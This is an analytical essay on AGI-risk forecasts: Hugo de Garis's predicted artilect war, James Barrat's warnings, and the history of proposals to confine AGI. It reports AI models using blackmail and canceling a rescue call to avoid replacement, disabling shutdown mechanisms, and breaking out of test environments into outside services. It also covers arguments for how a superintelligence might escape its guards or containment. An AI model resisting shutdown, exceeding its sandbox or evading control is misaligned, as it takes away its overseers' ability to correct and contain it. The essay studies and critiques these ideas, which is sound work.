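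De Garis then predicted how the argument would turn into a war. Household robots improve with every model until their owners begin to wonder whether there should be a limit. Political parties form around the three positions. As people panic, some assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories. The Terrans realize they must act before the artilects are too strong to fight. They seize the world government that de Garis expected by mid-century and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists have prepared and strike back. Billions of people die, an outcome he called "gigadeath".

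De Garis estimated the war's death toll by extending a trend. By his figures, the Napoleonic Wars killed about 1 million people, the First World War 20 million, and the Second World War 50 to 100 million. That is at least a fiftyfold rise in about 130 years, and another fiftyfold rise would bring the toll into the billions by the 2070s. But the trend rests on only three wars, and no war since 1945 has continued it.

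De Garis's argument that disagreement would lead to massacre is even weaker. Terrans who controlled a world government could outlaw artilects and inspect the places where people might build them. In his condensed version, de Garis went from opposition to extermination without considering treaties and inspections like those Joy had proposed.

### A builder who made the case against building

De Garis spent his career working on the technology he warned about. *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) described a plan to control a robot kitten with a brain of 75 million artificial neurons. The two meant to develop its circuits through simulated Darwinian evolution on reprogrammable chips. De Garis later moved to China, where he directed a four-year project to build a brain from 15,000 evolved modules.

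In the 2001 version of the book, de Garis explained why he didn't stop. The prospect of building godlike creatures filled him with "religious awe", but he was also terrified of where it might lead, and he called himself "schizophrenic" about it. In the 2005 edition he wrote that his "ultimate goal" was for humanity, or at least part of it, to "go Cosmist" and succeed. He had told the Discovery Channel in 2000 that he was glad he would die peacefully in his bed, but that the war would probably destroy his grandchildren. The Terrans in his book accuse the Cosmists of supreme selfishness, and it is hard to see how he could have answered that charge.

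De Garis was only partly an advocate of restriction, because he accepted the Terrans' account of the danger but, on balance, still wanted the machines built. He also proposed little beyond a public debate and work by philosophers on an "artilect ethics". He mentioned a cap on machine intelligence only as a possibility that anxious robot owners might one day ask about. He thought commerce and the US-China military rivalry would make artilects almost unstoppable unless a mass political movement blocked them.

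De Garis used to end his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects (godlike machines) despite the risk of extermination. The result was usually between 60/40 and 40/60, and he thought such an even split would make the war more bitter. The votes are poor evidence for a war, because people who attend a lecture on artilects are not a representative sample of humanity. He also noticed that most of them were as torn as he was, and people with such mixed feelings seem unlikely to fight a war of extermination over the question.

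### Early reactions

Some transhumanists took the idea seriously from the start. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), the programmer Hal Finney summarized an interview that de Garis had given to *Wired*. Finney thought the scenario resembled one of Hans Moravec's, in which the machines move into space and leave the earth alone for some time. De Garis later granted that his Terrans might hope for such a departure, but he thought they would prepare for the worst.

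Other readers classified the forecast by genre without examining its reasoning. An early version of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* compared it to the film *The Terminator*. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, included de Garis in what he called "Apocalyptic AI", popular writing by roboticists that follows the pattern of Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. De Garis had little reason to object to the religious comparison, since he had called Cosmism a scientist's religion himself. His colleagues' complaint about hardware was a better criticism than either comparison, because a forecast can resemble a film or scripture and still be right.

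### Who has taken up the idea?

De Garis's most enthusiastic recent reader is Joe Allen, a populist writer who attacks transhumanism. Allen wrote *Countdown to Gigadeath* after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject. He judged de Garis's future "the most gruesome" of all those that transhumanists imagine, and also "the most honest". He presented de Garis as a builder who openly admits that he would risk everyone's life to create a digital god. This is effective rhetoric, but de Garis's confession isn't evidence about other developers' motives. Allen also didn't fully believe the forecast. He called himself more of an agnostic about superhuman AI than a believer, and thought an ordinary nuclear war with Russia or China might well come first.

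Allen also suggested that de Garis might matter most for his influence on Chinese technology, but conceded that nobody knows how much expertise he passed on. It was probably not much. His Chinese brain project had a budget of 3 million yuan, then worth less than half a million dollars, and developers do not build today's leading AI systems from separately evolved modules.

A similar forecast has appeared in military writing, apparently independently of de Garis. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) divided opinion on AGI into three "tribes". "Boomers" doubt that AGI will arrive, "doomers" expect a catastrophe, and "groomers" think AGI is unstoppable and want to manage its arrival. He also expected some "neo-Luddites" to turn to violence. None of his 108 endnotes cites de Garis. He relied instead on Nick Bostrom, on Eliezer Yudkowsky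 and his co-author Nate Soares, and on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

Like de Garis, whose Terrans must strike before the artilects exist, Zweibelson thought an attacker would have limited time to act. He warned that a government losing the race to AGI might consider a nuclear first strike, because its rival would be vulnerable only until it could use the new system. Unlike the Terrans, who don't want anyone to have AGI, his attackers are afraid of someone else getting it first. Zweibelson's scenario is the more plausible path to war, since governments already have the weapons and nobody has to seize control of the world beforehand.

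De Garis still hasn't settled the question. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026) summarizes a 90-minute interview with him, apparently conducted by Roman Yampolskiy. According to the summary, current AI systems impress him, and he treats them almost as intellectual companions. He doubts that humanity can guarantee long-term control over machines that keep improving themselves, which is the main premise of the Terran case, but he "remains torn" about the conclusion.

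### Cosmists and Terrans today

Effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, most resemble de Garis's Cosmists. The Independent summarized their pitch to recruits as a choice between "technological godhood" and the slow death of the species by stagnation. The Cosmists take the same view of stopping at the human level. Among the accelerationists' opponents, Stop AI most resembles the Terrans because it wants a permanent ban.

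The likeness is limited. A Cosmist would accept human extinction to create something greater, but most of the case for accelerating AI is about what it would do for people. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for instance, believes AI will be the most beneficial invention in human history. Many accelerationists don't work on AI at all. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* attributes the movement's wider appeal to technologists' frustration with public worry about their industry, which is a much more ordinary motive than the Cosmists' wish to build godlike machines.

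Many people who want a pause aren't Terrans either. According to Asterisk, Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to build an AGI that wouldn't wipe out humanity. PauseAI, too, would let development resume on conditions that include proof of safety. De Garis's Terrans are also horrified by the thought of their children becoming something alien, and proof of safety wouldn't address that.

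The accelerationists and their best-known critics may want much the same future. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* imagines a map of ideologies five feet wide, with accelerationism about an inch from effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the work on AI safety. Researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms and exploited workers, are about three feet from both. De Garis had no camp for those researchers, or for people who doubt that AGI is coming.

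De Garis expected the split over AGI to become the main division in politics, as the split between capitalists and communists had been. So far it cuts across older political divisions. Opponents of AGI include Allen, on the populist right, and Bill McKibben, on the environmental left. No major party has formed around the question.

### Why pause campaigners rarely cite him

No campaigner appears to have explained why de Garis is missing from the case for a pause, but there are several likely reasons. He wanted artilects built, and he offered no policy that anyone could adopt. He expected them to come from evolved circuits, quantum computers and atomic-scale memory, which have little to do with the language models that alarmed people in 2023. Worse, the opponents of AGI in his story, the Terrans, commit mass murder. They would rather "kill off a few million Cosmists" than let billions of people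 die, and a group that keeps its protests legal has nothing to gain from being compared to them.

De Garis also later published antisemitic writings. These would give any campaigner good reason to avoid him, but there is no evidence that campaigners leave him out because of them.

### Violence without a war

One of de Garis's grimmest predictions has partly come true. Five days after the attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's house, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that someone was going to kill one of the company's top executives. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) also reports that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Officers found that the man accused of the attempted firebombing had a manifesto advocating killing AI executives and investors. He has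 pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson.

This falls short of what de Garis described. He expected a public panicked by ever-smarter robots to turn to assassination and sabotage, while organized Terrans prepared for war. Police did look into whether the suspect had an accomplice, but they were trying to identify one woman who had telephoned his hotel (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July.

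De Garis predicted the war for the second half of the century, so its absence in 2026 doesn't refute him. But he was wrong about part of how it would start. In 2001 he thought millions of people might own talking household robots within about a decade, and that the robots' steady improvement would set off the debate over AGI. Chatbots set it off instead, about a decade later than he expected. He was right that rivalry between the United States and China would make AI harder to stop, and that rivalry also worries Zweibelson.

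## Was James Barrat's 2013 warning borne out?

James Barrat reported on the people who built AI, unlike de Garis, who had built it himself. In 2000, while making a television documentary about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer turns on its crew, he interviewed Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Kurzweil and Brooks looked forward to sharing the planet with machines smarter than people. Barrat recalled in Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, an interview about his new book, *Our Final Invention* (2013), that Clarke expected a struggle for survival that people would lose. Barrat had been an optimist too, but Clarke's answer led him to ask AI developers what could go wrong.

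### The argument of the book

In *Our Final Invention*, Barrat took from Clarke the premise that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, not the fastest or strongest, so a more intelligent machine would steer it instead. Barrat argued that such a machine could harm people without disliking them, as farmers plow up the dens of field mice without hating mice. He warned readers against imagining a murderous computer like the one in Clarke's story, but thought it just as irrational to expect a machine to love its makers.

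His second premise, about what such a machine would want, came from a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Suppose engineers build a system to pick stocks. It will make more good picks if no one switches it off, and more still if it has extra money and computing power. A system clever enough to notice this has a reason to prevent its own shutdown and gather resources, even though nobody gave it those aims. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Ronald Bailey, who later wrote against the pause letter, reviewed the book for Reason in *Is Skynet Inevitable?* and listed four of these "drives": efficiency, creativity, self-preservation and the acquisition of resources.

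Omohundro's argument applies only if designers have not deliberately counteracted the drives. Barrat kept this condition in a 2015 article for HuffPost, writing that the drives would put machines on a collision course with people "unless we design them very carefully". Omohundro (2015), in *Huffington Post article supporting our work!*, thanked him for the support.

The third premise was the "intelligence explosion", an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, and people would fall far behind. Barrat thought an AGI might become superintelligent within hours.

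Barrat also discovered that Good had come to doubt the opening claim of his 1965 paper, that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from the book, Barrat described how Good's former assistant gave him an autobiographical note that Good had written in 1998 for an awards ceremony but never read aloud. Writing in the third person, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

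Barrat's last argument was about competition. He told Smithsonian magazine that human-level intelligence at the price of a computer would be the most lucrative commodity in history, and armies wanted it for weapons. Developers racing to build it would use whatever worked first, and an unsafe design is easier to build than a safe one. Barrat expected neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules that programmers write, to play a big role in AGI. He thought they could never be verifiably safe, because nobody understands what happens between the input and the output.

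James C. Banks, who reviewed the book for the Washington Examiner in "Man vs. Machine", objected that machines have to get their drive from humans. He wrote that a robot avoids a hot oven only as far as a human mind has dictated. But Omohundro's argument already allows for this, because in it people supply the goal and the machine's self-protection follows from that goal.

The blogger Peter (2014) raised a harder problem in a review that shares the book's title, *Our Final Invention*. He thought a superintelligent system might follow a narrow reading of its instructions or might work out what its developers had meant, and he complained that Barrat had simply assumed the first. In reply, one could say that a machine might understand its developers' intentions and still not care about them, but Omohundro's reasoning shows only what follows if developers produce such a machine, not that they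 will.

### What the book proposed

Barrat considered several safeguards and doubted most of them. One was to keep the machine off every network under guard, but he argued that a machine millions of times smarter than its guards would persuade them to let it out. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hoped to make the first AGI friendly, but most leading laboratories were oblivious to the problem. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines. Barrat replied that many people would refuse and that an independent superintelligence would arrive first. He added that humans aren't reliably safe, so making them superintelligent might only multiply their aggression.

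He was more hopeful about Omohundro's idea of "scaffolding", in which engineers build a modest AI that they can prove safe, use it to help build a slightly more capable one, and prove that one safe before going further. Another suggestion was to build AIs from components that expire by default, so that a runaway system would soon stop working.

In 2013 Barrat shared Joy's fear of intelligent machines but, like Joy's critics, rejected relinquishment as infeasible, according to Bailey. Bailey agreed with Barrat, arguing much as Kurzweil had that a ban would leave the work to criminals and rogue regimes. Bailey also noted that Barrat ended with no grand proposal to regulate or ban AI, and offered the book as an invitation to "the most important conversation humanity can have".

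### Reviews of the book

Seth Baum, who researches catastrophic risks, praised Barrat's book, *Our Final Invention*, in *Scientific American* and disclosed his reasons to favor it. He knew Barrat, had received a free copy, and was an unpaid adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which features heavily in the book. The book also cites his research. Baum admired Barrat's clear explanations and the interviews with AI developers, but was less certain than Barrat that trouble was coming. He had surveyed AGI researchers in 2009 and found them divided about what would happen and when.

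In his review, Baum mainly criticized Barrat for giving only about half a chapter to what anyone could do about the danger. Baum thought it was possible to stop people from building dangerous AI, since nobody has an interest in destroying humanity, and he suggested that a ban on high-frequency trading might be a good place to start. He was thus more willing than Barrat to consider restrictions.

Peter was less impressed. He thought Barrat had presented Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideas in a slightly more organized but less rigorous form, and had shown too little curiosity about why many experts disagreed. He called the leap to superintelligence within hours the book's weakest claim, because many people who had worked on AGI thought it too improbable to deserve much attention. He asked what would happen if an AGI took years to become superhuman, and whether someone who put the chance of a takeover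 at one percent should worry. Allison Berke, who reviewed Barrat's book alongside ones by Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, answered the second question indirectly, arguing that nobody needs to imagine a doomsday scenario to see how hard it is to make digital tools safe and secure.

In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made much of the same case far more rigorously, and it soon replaced Barrat's book as the work specialists argued about.

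### *The Intelligence Explosion* and the 2026 interview

A new edition of *Our Final Invention* appeared in Britain in July 2023, four months after the pause letter. The publisher, in a description that Jonathan Ball's *Our Final Invention* reproduces, credits Barrat with having "predicted much" of the intelligence explosion now under way. This is advertising, and it uses "intelligence explosion" loosely. Good meant machines designing their own successors without people, and no machine was doing that by then, though chatbots had astonished the public.

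Barrat's second book on the subject, *The Intelligence Explosion*, came out in September 2025. It describes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft as racing toward AGI with systems they do not understand. Kirkus Reviews called the book gripping and recommended its plentiful notes. Publishers Weekly found few alternative perspectives in it and concluded that it "frightens more than it convinces". Peter had made much the same complaint eleven years earlier. Barrat had become gloomier since 2013, when he thought extinction likely if people did not begin to prepare very carefully. He now wrote that he didn't "think we're going to make it".

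The most generous verdict on him came in May 2026 from Evan Dawson, a public broadcaster in Rochester, New York. In WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), Dawson said that some people had once thought Barrat far-fetched but that he now looked "absolutely prescient". Dawson is not a neutral judge, since Barrat was one of the first guests on his program in January 2014 and Dawson called *Our Final Invention* one of the most important books of the century. His reason for the verdict was that many people now talk about alignment, the problem of getting AI to share human values. This is weak support, because it shows that Barrat raised the worry before it spread but not that the worry was correct.

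Barrat was more modest, saying that he had not originated most of the ideas, that Yudkowsky had been working on the danger since 2000, and that Omohundro "should be a household name". He had earlier told Smithsonian magazine that his book had about 30 pages of endnotes acknowledging such people. He also volunteered that he had mistakenly expected the National Security Agency or some other part of government to create AGI first, because it had an enormous secret budget and most of today's AI companies did not yet exist.

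### How the forecasts have held up

Barrat was too hard on himself about the government. Around the time of the first book, he told Smithsonian magazine that AGI was "job number one" for Google, IBM, and military and intelligence agencies, and that profit was the main motive. In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), he said that the best programmers had gone to the companies instead of the military. He had also insisted that Google must have an AGI project, although Peter Norvig of Google denied it. The blogger who criticized him thought the evidence showed only that Google would like to have AGI. That was fair, but before the blogger's review came out, Google had bought DeepMind, a company that intended to build AGI.

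Barrat's dates are harder to score. Macmillan, the publisher of *Our Final Invention*, wrote in its summary that AI could match human intelligence "in as little as a decade". That forecast can hardly fail, because it gives only the earliest date. In 2017 Barrat more definitely expected AGI in about 2030, or perhaps as early as 2025. The AI developers he had polled some years before gave an average date of 2045. Barrat said in May 2026 that AGI did not yet exist, so 2025 was too early, but 2030 now looks much more reasonable than it did when he chose it.

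Barrat was right about neural networks, whose developers still can't fully explain how they produce their answers. This may be his most impressive forecast, because he made it before neural networks dominated the field. He admitted in 2017 that the speed of their success had surprised him. He went too far when he wrote that nobody could ever predict the output of such a system. Developers can measure how a model usually behaves, though they cannot guarantee how it will behave in situations they haven't tested.

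Researchers have tested the claim about self-preservation directly. In 2025, Anthropic gave AI models control of a fictional company's email, let them discover that an executive planned to replace them, and left them information they could use for blackmail. Models from several companies used it, many of them in most trials. In other researchers' experiments, some models disabled a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a set of problems. Barrat told Dawson that such results showed AI exhibiting all of Omohundro's traits. He also said that an AI had arranged for its maker to be gassed because the maker planned to unplug it.

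Barrat seems to have misremembered a variant of Anthropic's test in which the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Many models canceled it. The executive was fictional, and Anthropic described the situation as extremely contrived. Barrat told listeners that the AI had acted only "in a toy way", but he also called such stories real.

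The experiments support Omohundro's reasoning up to a point. A model that disables a shutdown mechanism to finish its work is doing what he predicted, for the reason he gave. But the models had also been trained on many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, and a test scenario with one obvious villainous option may have prompted them to continue the story. How often they misbehaved varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions, which fits badly with a drive that every capable system must have. AI systems have also sometimes overstepped their limits outside staged tests, but with far smaller consequences than Barrat feared.

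Barrat nonetheless said in the interview that Omohundro had "proved mathematically" that AI would covet resources and would not want anyone to turn it off. Barrat left out the condition about careful design that he had included in 2015. Omohundro drew on the economic theory of rational agents, which describes an ideal decision-maker with consistent preferences. A proof about such an agent cannot establish how closely a trained neural network resembles one.

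Barrat's main evidence that AI would seek resources was the size of data centers. A listener objected, correctly, that people were building them. Barrat could only reply that data centers would soon be building themselves.

AI has improved over several years, with engineers training each new generation, and it now surpasses experts at some tasks but remains clumsy at others. Nobody has yet seen an AGI make itself superintelligent in hours. Progress so far is closer to the slower course that Peter wanted Barrat to consider. This does not refute Good, whose argument applies only once machines are better than people at designing machines, and AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

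In 2013 Barrat thought that most developers were oblivious to the danger, and he complained that experts would mention it only in the last few minutes of a lecture. Dawson pointed out that Anthropic's leaders now spend much of their interviews on it. They have still gone on building more powerful systems. Ignorance was therefore not the main obstacle, and Good's explanation, that competition keeps developers from stopping, has held up better than Barrat's.

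Barrat regarded one part of his warning as new. He told Smithsonian magazine that people would misuse AI long before it reached human level, and that there would be accidents and crimes along the way. This has happened. Criminals use AI for fraud and forgery, and armies use it to choose targets. But this was his least controversial prediction, and it is weak evidence that a superintelligence would wipe people out.

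### From a conversation to "unplug it"

Barrat's remedy changed more than his diagnosis did.

| When | Where | What Barrat wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | *Our Final Invention* | A public conversation, with no plan to regulate or ban AI |
| Soon after the book | Smithsonian magazine | A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, in partnership with companies; a safety conference |
| 2015 | HuffPost | Some of the money from AI to go to ethics and the control problem |
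| 2017 | Mountain Beltway | An informed public that presses companies and votes for "AI stewardship" |
| 2025 | Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion* | Strong oversight, regulation and transparency |
| 2026 | WXXI | A halt to everything until an inspection agency exists |

Barrat had first imagined the agency as a place where developers would share ideas about security. By 2026 he wanted it to have the power to enter their facilities and refuse them permission to build, and he wanted all work to stop until it was running. "I have no reservation about saying let's just unplug it," he told Dawson. He also wanted AI off the internet and away from sensitive infrastructure, and a research program on the scale of Los Alamos to make it safe. Because he would let the work resume under inspection, this amounts to a pause, though a drastic one.

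Barrat's nuclear comparison was inaccurate. He said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without the approval of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but national regulators license power plants. The agency's inspectors mainly check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The body he was asking for would therefore have been more powerful than the agency.

Barrat had wanted a safety conference modeled on the biologists' moratorium and 1975 meeting at Asilomar, which the pause letter's organizers also took as their model. The Future of Life Institute held such a conference on AI at the same site in 2017. The participants endorsed a list of principles, but nobody suspended any research.

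Barrat had expected change to come mainly from public awareness, and in 2017 he still thought that enough informed people would force companies to take safety seriously. By 2026 the public had heard the warning and many leading scientists had repeated it, but he could see no change of course. He said he had given up trying to be measured because nobody with the power to act was acting. He now thought that only a "chastening accident", a phrase he borrowed from the ethicist Wendell Wallach, might frighten people into acting, and he doubted that AI would cause one that people could survive.

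Near the end of the program, a listener wrote in to say that China and Russia would continue if America stopped, and that intelligence services would continue even if every country signed a treaty. Bailey had given a similar reason for agreeing with Barrat's rejection of Joy. Barrat replied that China also wants to survive and that fear would eventually bring the two countries together. He also said he didn't think China's AI was that great, which was a poor argument when Chinese developers were only months behind the American leaders. He did not say how anyone would catch a government that signed the treaty and cheated, though he could have pointed to the size of the data centers.

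## What happened to the idea of keeping AGI confined?

When James Barrat said in 2026 that AI should come off the internet, he was returning to confinement, one of the oldest ideas about AGI safety. Confinement is a middle position between giving up the technology and releasing it. It appealed to people who thought a ban was hopeless, because a single laboratory could do it without anyone else's agreement. It also gave developers some protection if they had failed to give the machine good values, though even the people who worked on confinement had limited trust in it.

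### The early proposals

The idea goes back at least to Eric Drexler, the nanotechnologist whose molecular immune system Joy rejected. In 1986 Drexler suggested that people could keep superhuman machines behind physical barriers or built-in rules, and examine their results before using them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned by guards who thought a million times more slowly than they did, and he had little doubt that such a prisoner would eventually get free. He also expected built-in rules to fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favor the dangerous kind.

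Vinge did not propose a ban instead. He thought work on superhuman machines would continue even if every government were terrified of them, since a country that outlawed them would only ensure that someone else got them first. He hoped people could at least influence how it happened, for instance by using computers to extend their own intelligence.

David Chalmers was more optimistic at first. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), the futurist David Wood's account of a talk by Chalmers, describes a plan to evolve AI inside simulated worlds that people would create and monitor. Chalmers thought this was the most plausible and the safest route to superhuman AI. He added a rule of "no red pills", after the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill lets people out of a simulation.

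By the time he published the argument in 2010, Chalmers had decided that a perfectly sealed world was impossible, or at least pointless, since people had to observe it. The observers could also choose to let the system out at any time. He now thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He still recommended confining earlier systems, those around the human level or somewhat above it, for a testing period. Developers could watch them, leave the bad ones in isolation and connect the good ones to the world in stages. He also advised telling these systems as little as possible about human beings.

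The article started a small academic debate. In *The Singularity*, his reply to a symposium on it, Chalmers expressed thanks for 26 contributions. Roman Yampolskiy took up the engineering problem in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), where he reviewed existing methods and proposed a more secure protocol. He said it might delay the harm while letting humanity benefit. He suggested, among other things, asking only "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without the machine. For example, researchers with two promising approaches to a problem might ask which to try first. A good answer could save them years of work but would tell them nothing they could not have discovered themselves.

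In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling "oracle" AIs, which only answer questions, and found problems with every method. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy were only slightly more favorable in their survey, calling confinement a useful first line of defense.

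### The cost of a safe system

These writers all faced the same trade-off, because limiting what a system can do to the world also limits its usefulness to the people who built it. Nobody gains anything from Chalmers's simulated world if nothing ever leaves it. Restricting a superintelligence to Yampolskiy's safe questions allows some benefit, but excludes the questions people would most want it to answer, the ones humans could never answer alone. An oracle that designs new medicines would be far more valuable, but its owners would be acting on designs they did not fully understand.

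Vinge had seen that the trade-off matters even more when developers are competing, and Chalmers saw this too. When he discussed the subject at the U.S. military academy at West Point, cadets and staff generally agreed that the government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Chalmers acknowledged that competition might lead developers to ignore safety constraints. He then largely set the problem aside and asked which constraints would be good in principle.

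The case for confinement had a large gap, because even a perfect box protects people only from the system inside it. If one laboratory confines its AGI and a rival releases a similar one a year later, confinement has only delayed the danger by a year. The early papers dealt mostly with whether anyone could build a good enough box, and much less with what would make every developer use one. A laboratory could adopt confinement on its own, but protecting the world for long would require something like a treaty.

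### Chatbots and the open internet

Commercial developers did almost the opposite of what Chalmers had recommended. He wanted AI systems to learn as little as possible about people, but companies trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing. OpenAI began selling programmers access to its GPT-3 model in 2020 and opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. On 23 March 2023, the day after the date on the pause letter, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services.

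In December 2021, OpenAI introduced WebGPT, an experimental version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. The company acknowledged that giving a model web access during training was itself a risk. It judged GPT-3 nowhere near capable enough to exploit this access dangerously, but warned that the risk would grow as models improved.

OpenAI's judgment that GPT-3 did not need to be confined was reasonable. The confinement researchers had written about AGI, and a company could accept all their arguments and still see no need to confine a program that often failed at arithmetic. But a company that reasons this way has to decide how capable a model must be before it is confined, and OpenAI did not name a level. As models improved, companies built more of their products around web access, which made confinement steadily more expensive.

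Max Tegmark used this history to argue for the pause. In an essay for TIME that April, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) gave a "Don't-do-list" that he described as conventional past wisdom about powerful AI: don't teach it to write code, connect it to the internet, give it a public API (a channel that lets other people's programs use it) or start an arms race. He wrote that the industry had broken all these rules and had thereby shown it could not regulate itself.

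Tegmark was right about what companies had done, but he overstated support for the rules by calling them "conventional wisdom". Most AI developers had never accepted such rules, and he named nobody who had held these views, apart from quoting I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion. Only the rules on the internet and the API are about confinement. His reason for the rule against coding was that an AI able to program could help to improve itself.

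The list is better evidence for Vinge's prediction about competition than for bad faith. Tegmark believed that the heads of the AI companies had the best intentions, and blamed the race between them for making restraint so difficult. A chatbot without web access or a public API would have been safer but a worse product. Tegmark's conclusion that "no player can pause alone" applies equally to confinement.

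### Yampolskiy's change of position

Yampolskiy spent years designing ways to confine AGI and now thinks nobody should build it. He had never relied completely on confinement. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012), he reviewed it as one of many proposals for dealing with machines that might be superintelligent but lack common sense. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) went further and called it misguided to try to limit the harm from AI by constraining its behavior. They wanted engineers to build systems that would maximize what humans value. Yet Yampolskiy kept working on containment, and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) offered guidelines for software in which researchers could study AI programs of any level of intelligence with some safety.

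Yampolskiy then began to ask what any safeguard could achieve. His *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presented what he called an impossibility result. Suppose a person could always predict exactly what a more intelligent system would decide. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent. So nobody can reliably predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if everyone knows its final goal.

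His 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, combined this with similar arguments about the limits of explaining and verifying AI. He found no proof that people could control a superintelligence, and he argued that developers should provide one before building it. In later interviews he has urged them not to build superintelligence at all, and instead to make narrow systems for particular problems, such as curing a disease.

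Yampolskiy's opinion of confinement has changed less than this suggests, since even in 2011 he claimed only that it might delay the harm. He has changed his mind mainly about the remedy. His survey with Sotala rejected relinquishment as not viable, but he now wants people to give up superintelligence, though not AI in general. The survey's objections about uncooperative countries and the advantage of being first still apply. He has answered that developers have a selfish reason to stop, because they would die along with everyone else. This can only persuade developers who already agree with him about the danger, and few developers put the risk anywhere near his 99.99%.

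### Is control impossible?

The most rigorous argument against containment comes from the theory of computation. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases its argument on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever.

A perfect safety checker could decide whether any program would ever harm people. Given any harmless calculation, someone could write a program that runs it and then does something harmful. That program would be harmful only if the calculation stops, so the checker could determine whether any calculation stops. Turing proved this impossible, so no perfect checker can exist.

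The proof is sound, but safety does not require a perfect checker. Similar reasoning shows that no program can check all software for ordinary bugs, yet engineers have proved that particular compilers and control systems work correctly by writing them in a form they can verify. A cautious checker could likewise reject every program it could not prove safe. It would also reject many harmless programs, trading usefulness for safety. The theorem does not settle whether any useful AGI could pass such a check. Today's neural networks are poor candidates, for reasons Barrat gave in 2013.

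Yampolskiy's result about prediction has a similar limit. A beginner playing chess against a champion cannot predict the champion's moves but can predict who will win. To be safe, people need to know that a system will stay within certain bounds. Confinement was attractive because they may be able to know this without predicting everything the system does.

Yampolskiy has a better argument about time. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, calling it a "perpetual safety machine". If the chance of a disastrous failure is one percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and it falls almost to zero over a long enough time.

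One reply is that the risk could fall below one percent, because even partial control over moderately capable systems would give engineers time to find and correct faults. Since 2023 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in California, has tested safeguards designed to work even if a model is trying to subvert them. Its researchers hope to get useful work safely out of systems less powerful than a superintelligence, which is close to what Chalmers wanted from his testing period. They do not claim that the safeguards would contain a superintelligence.

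But this reply has the same flaw as Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses, since people might not survive the first failure to control a superintelligence. Yampolskiy therefore has a strong case against building one with present methods. To justify a permanent ban, though, he needs to show that no method could ever work, and his case for that is much weaker.

### OpenAI's return to confinement

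OpenAI came to favor confinement again in 2026, after failures that people could survive. In July some of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August it was still holding back its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success.

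A less dramatic incident led to a broader pause. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent training on search tasks was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it reached the public internet and used a chatbot service there. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quoted OpenAI's admission that its safety case, its argument for why the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not do this. OpenAI stopped the run, then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

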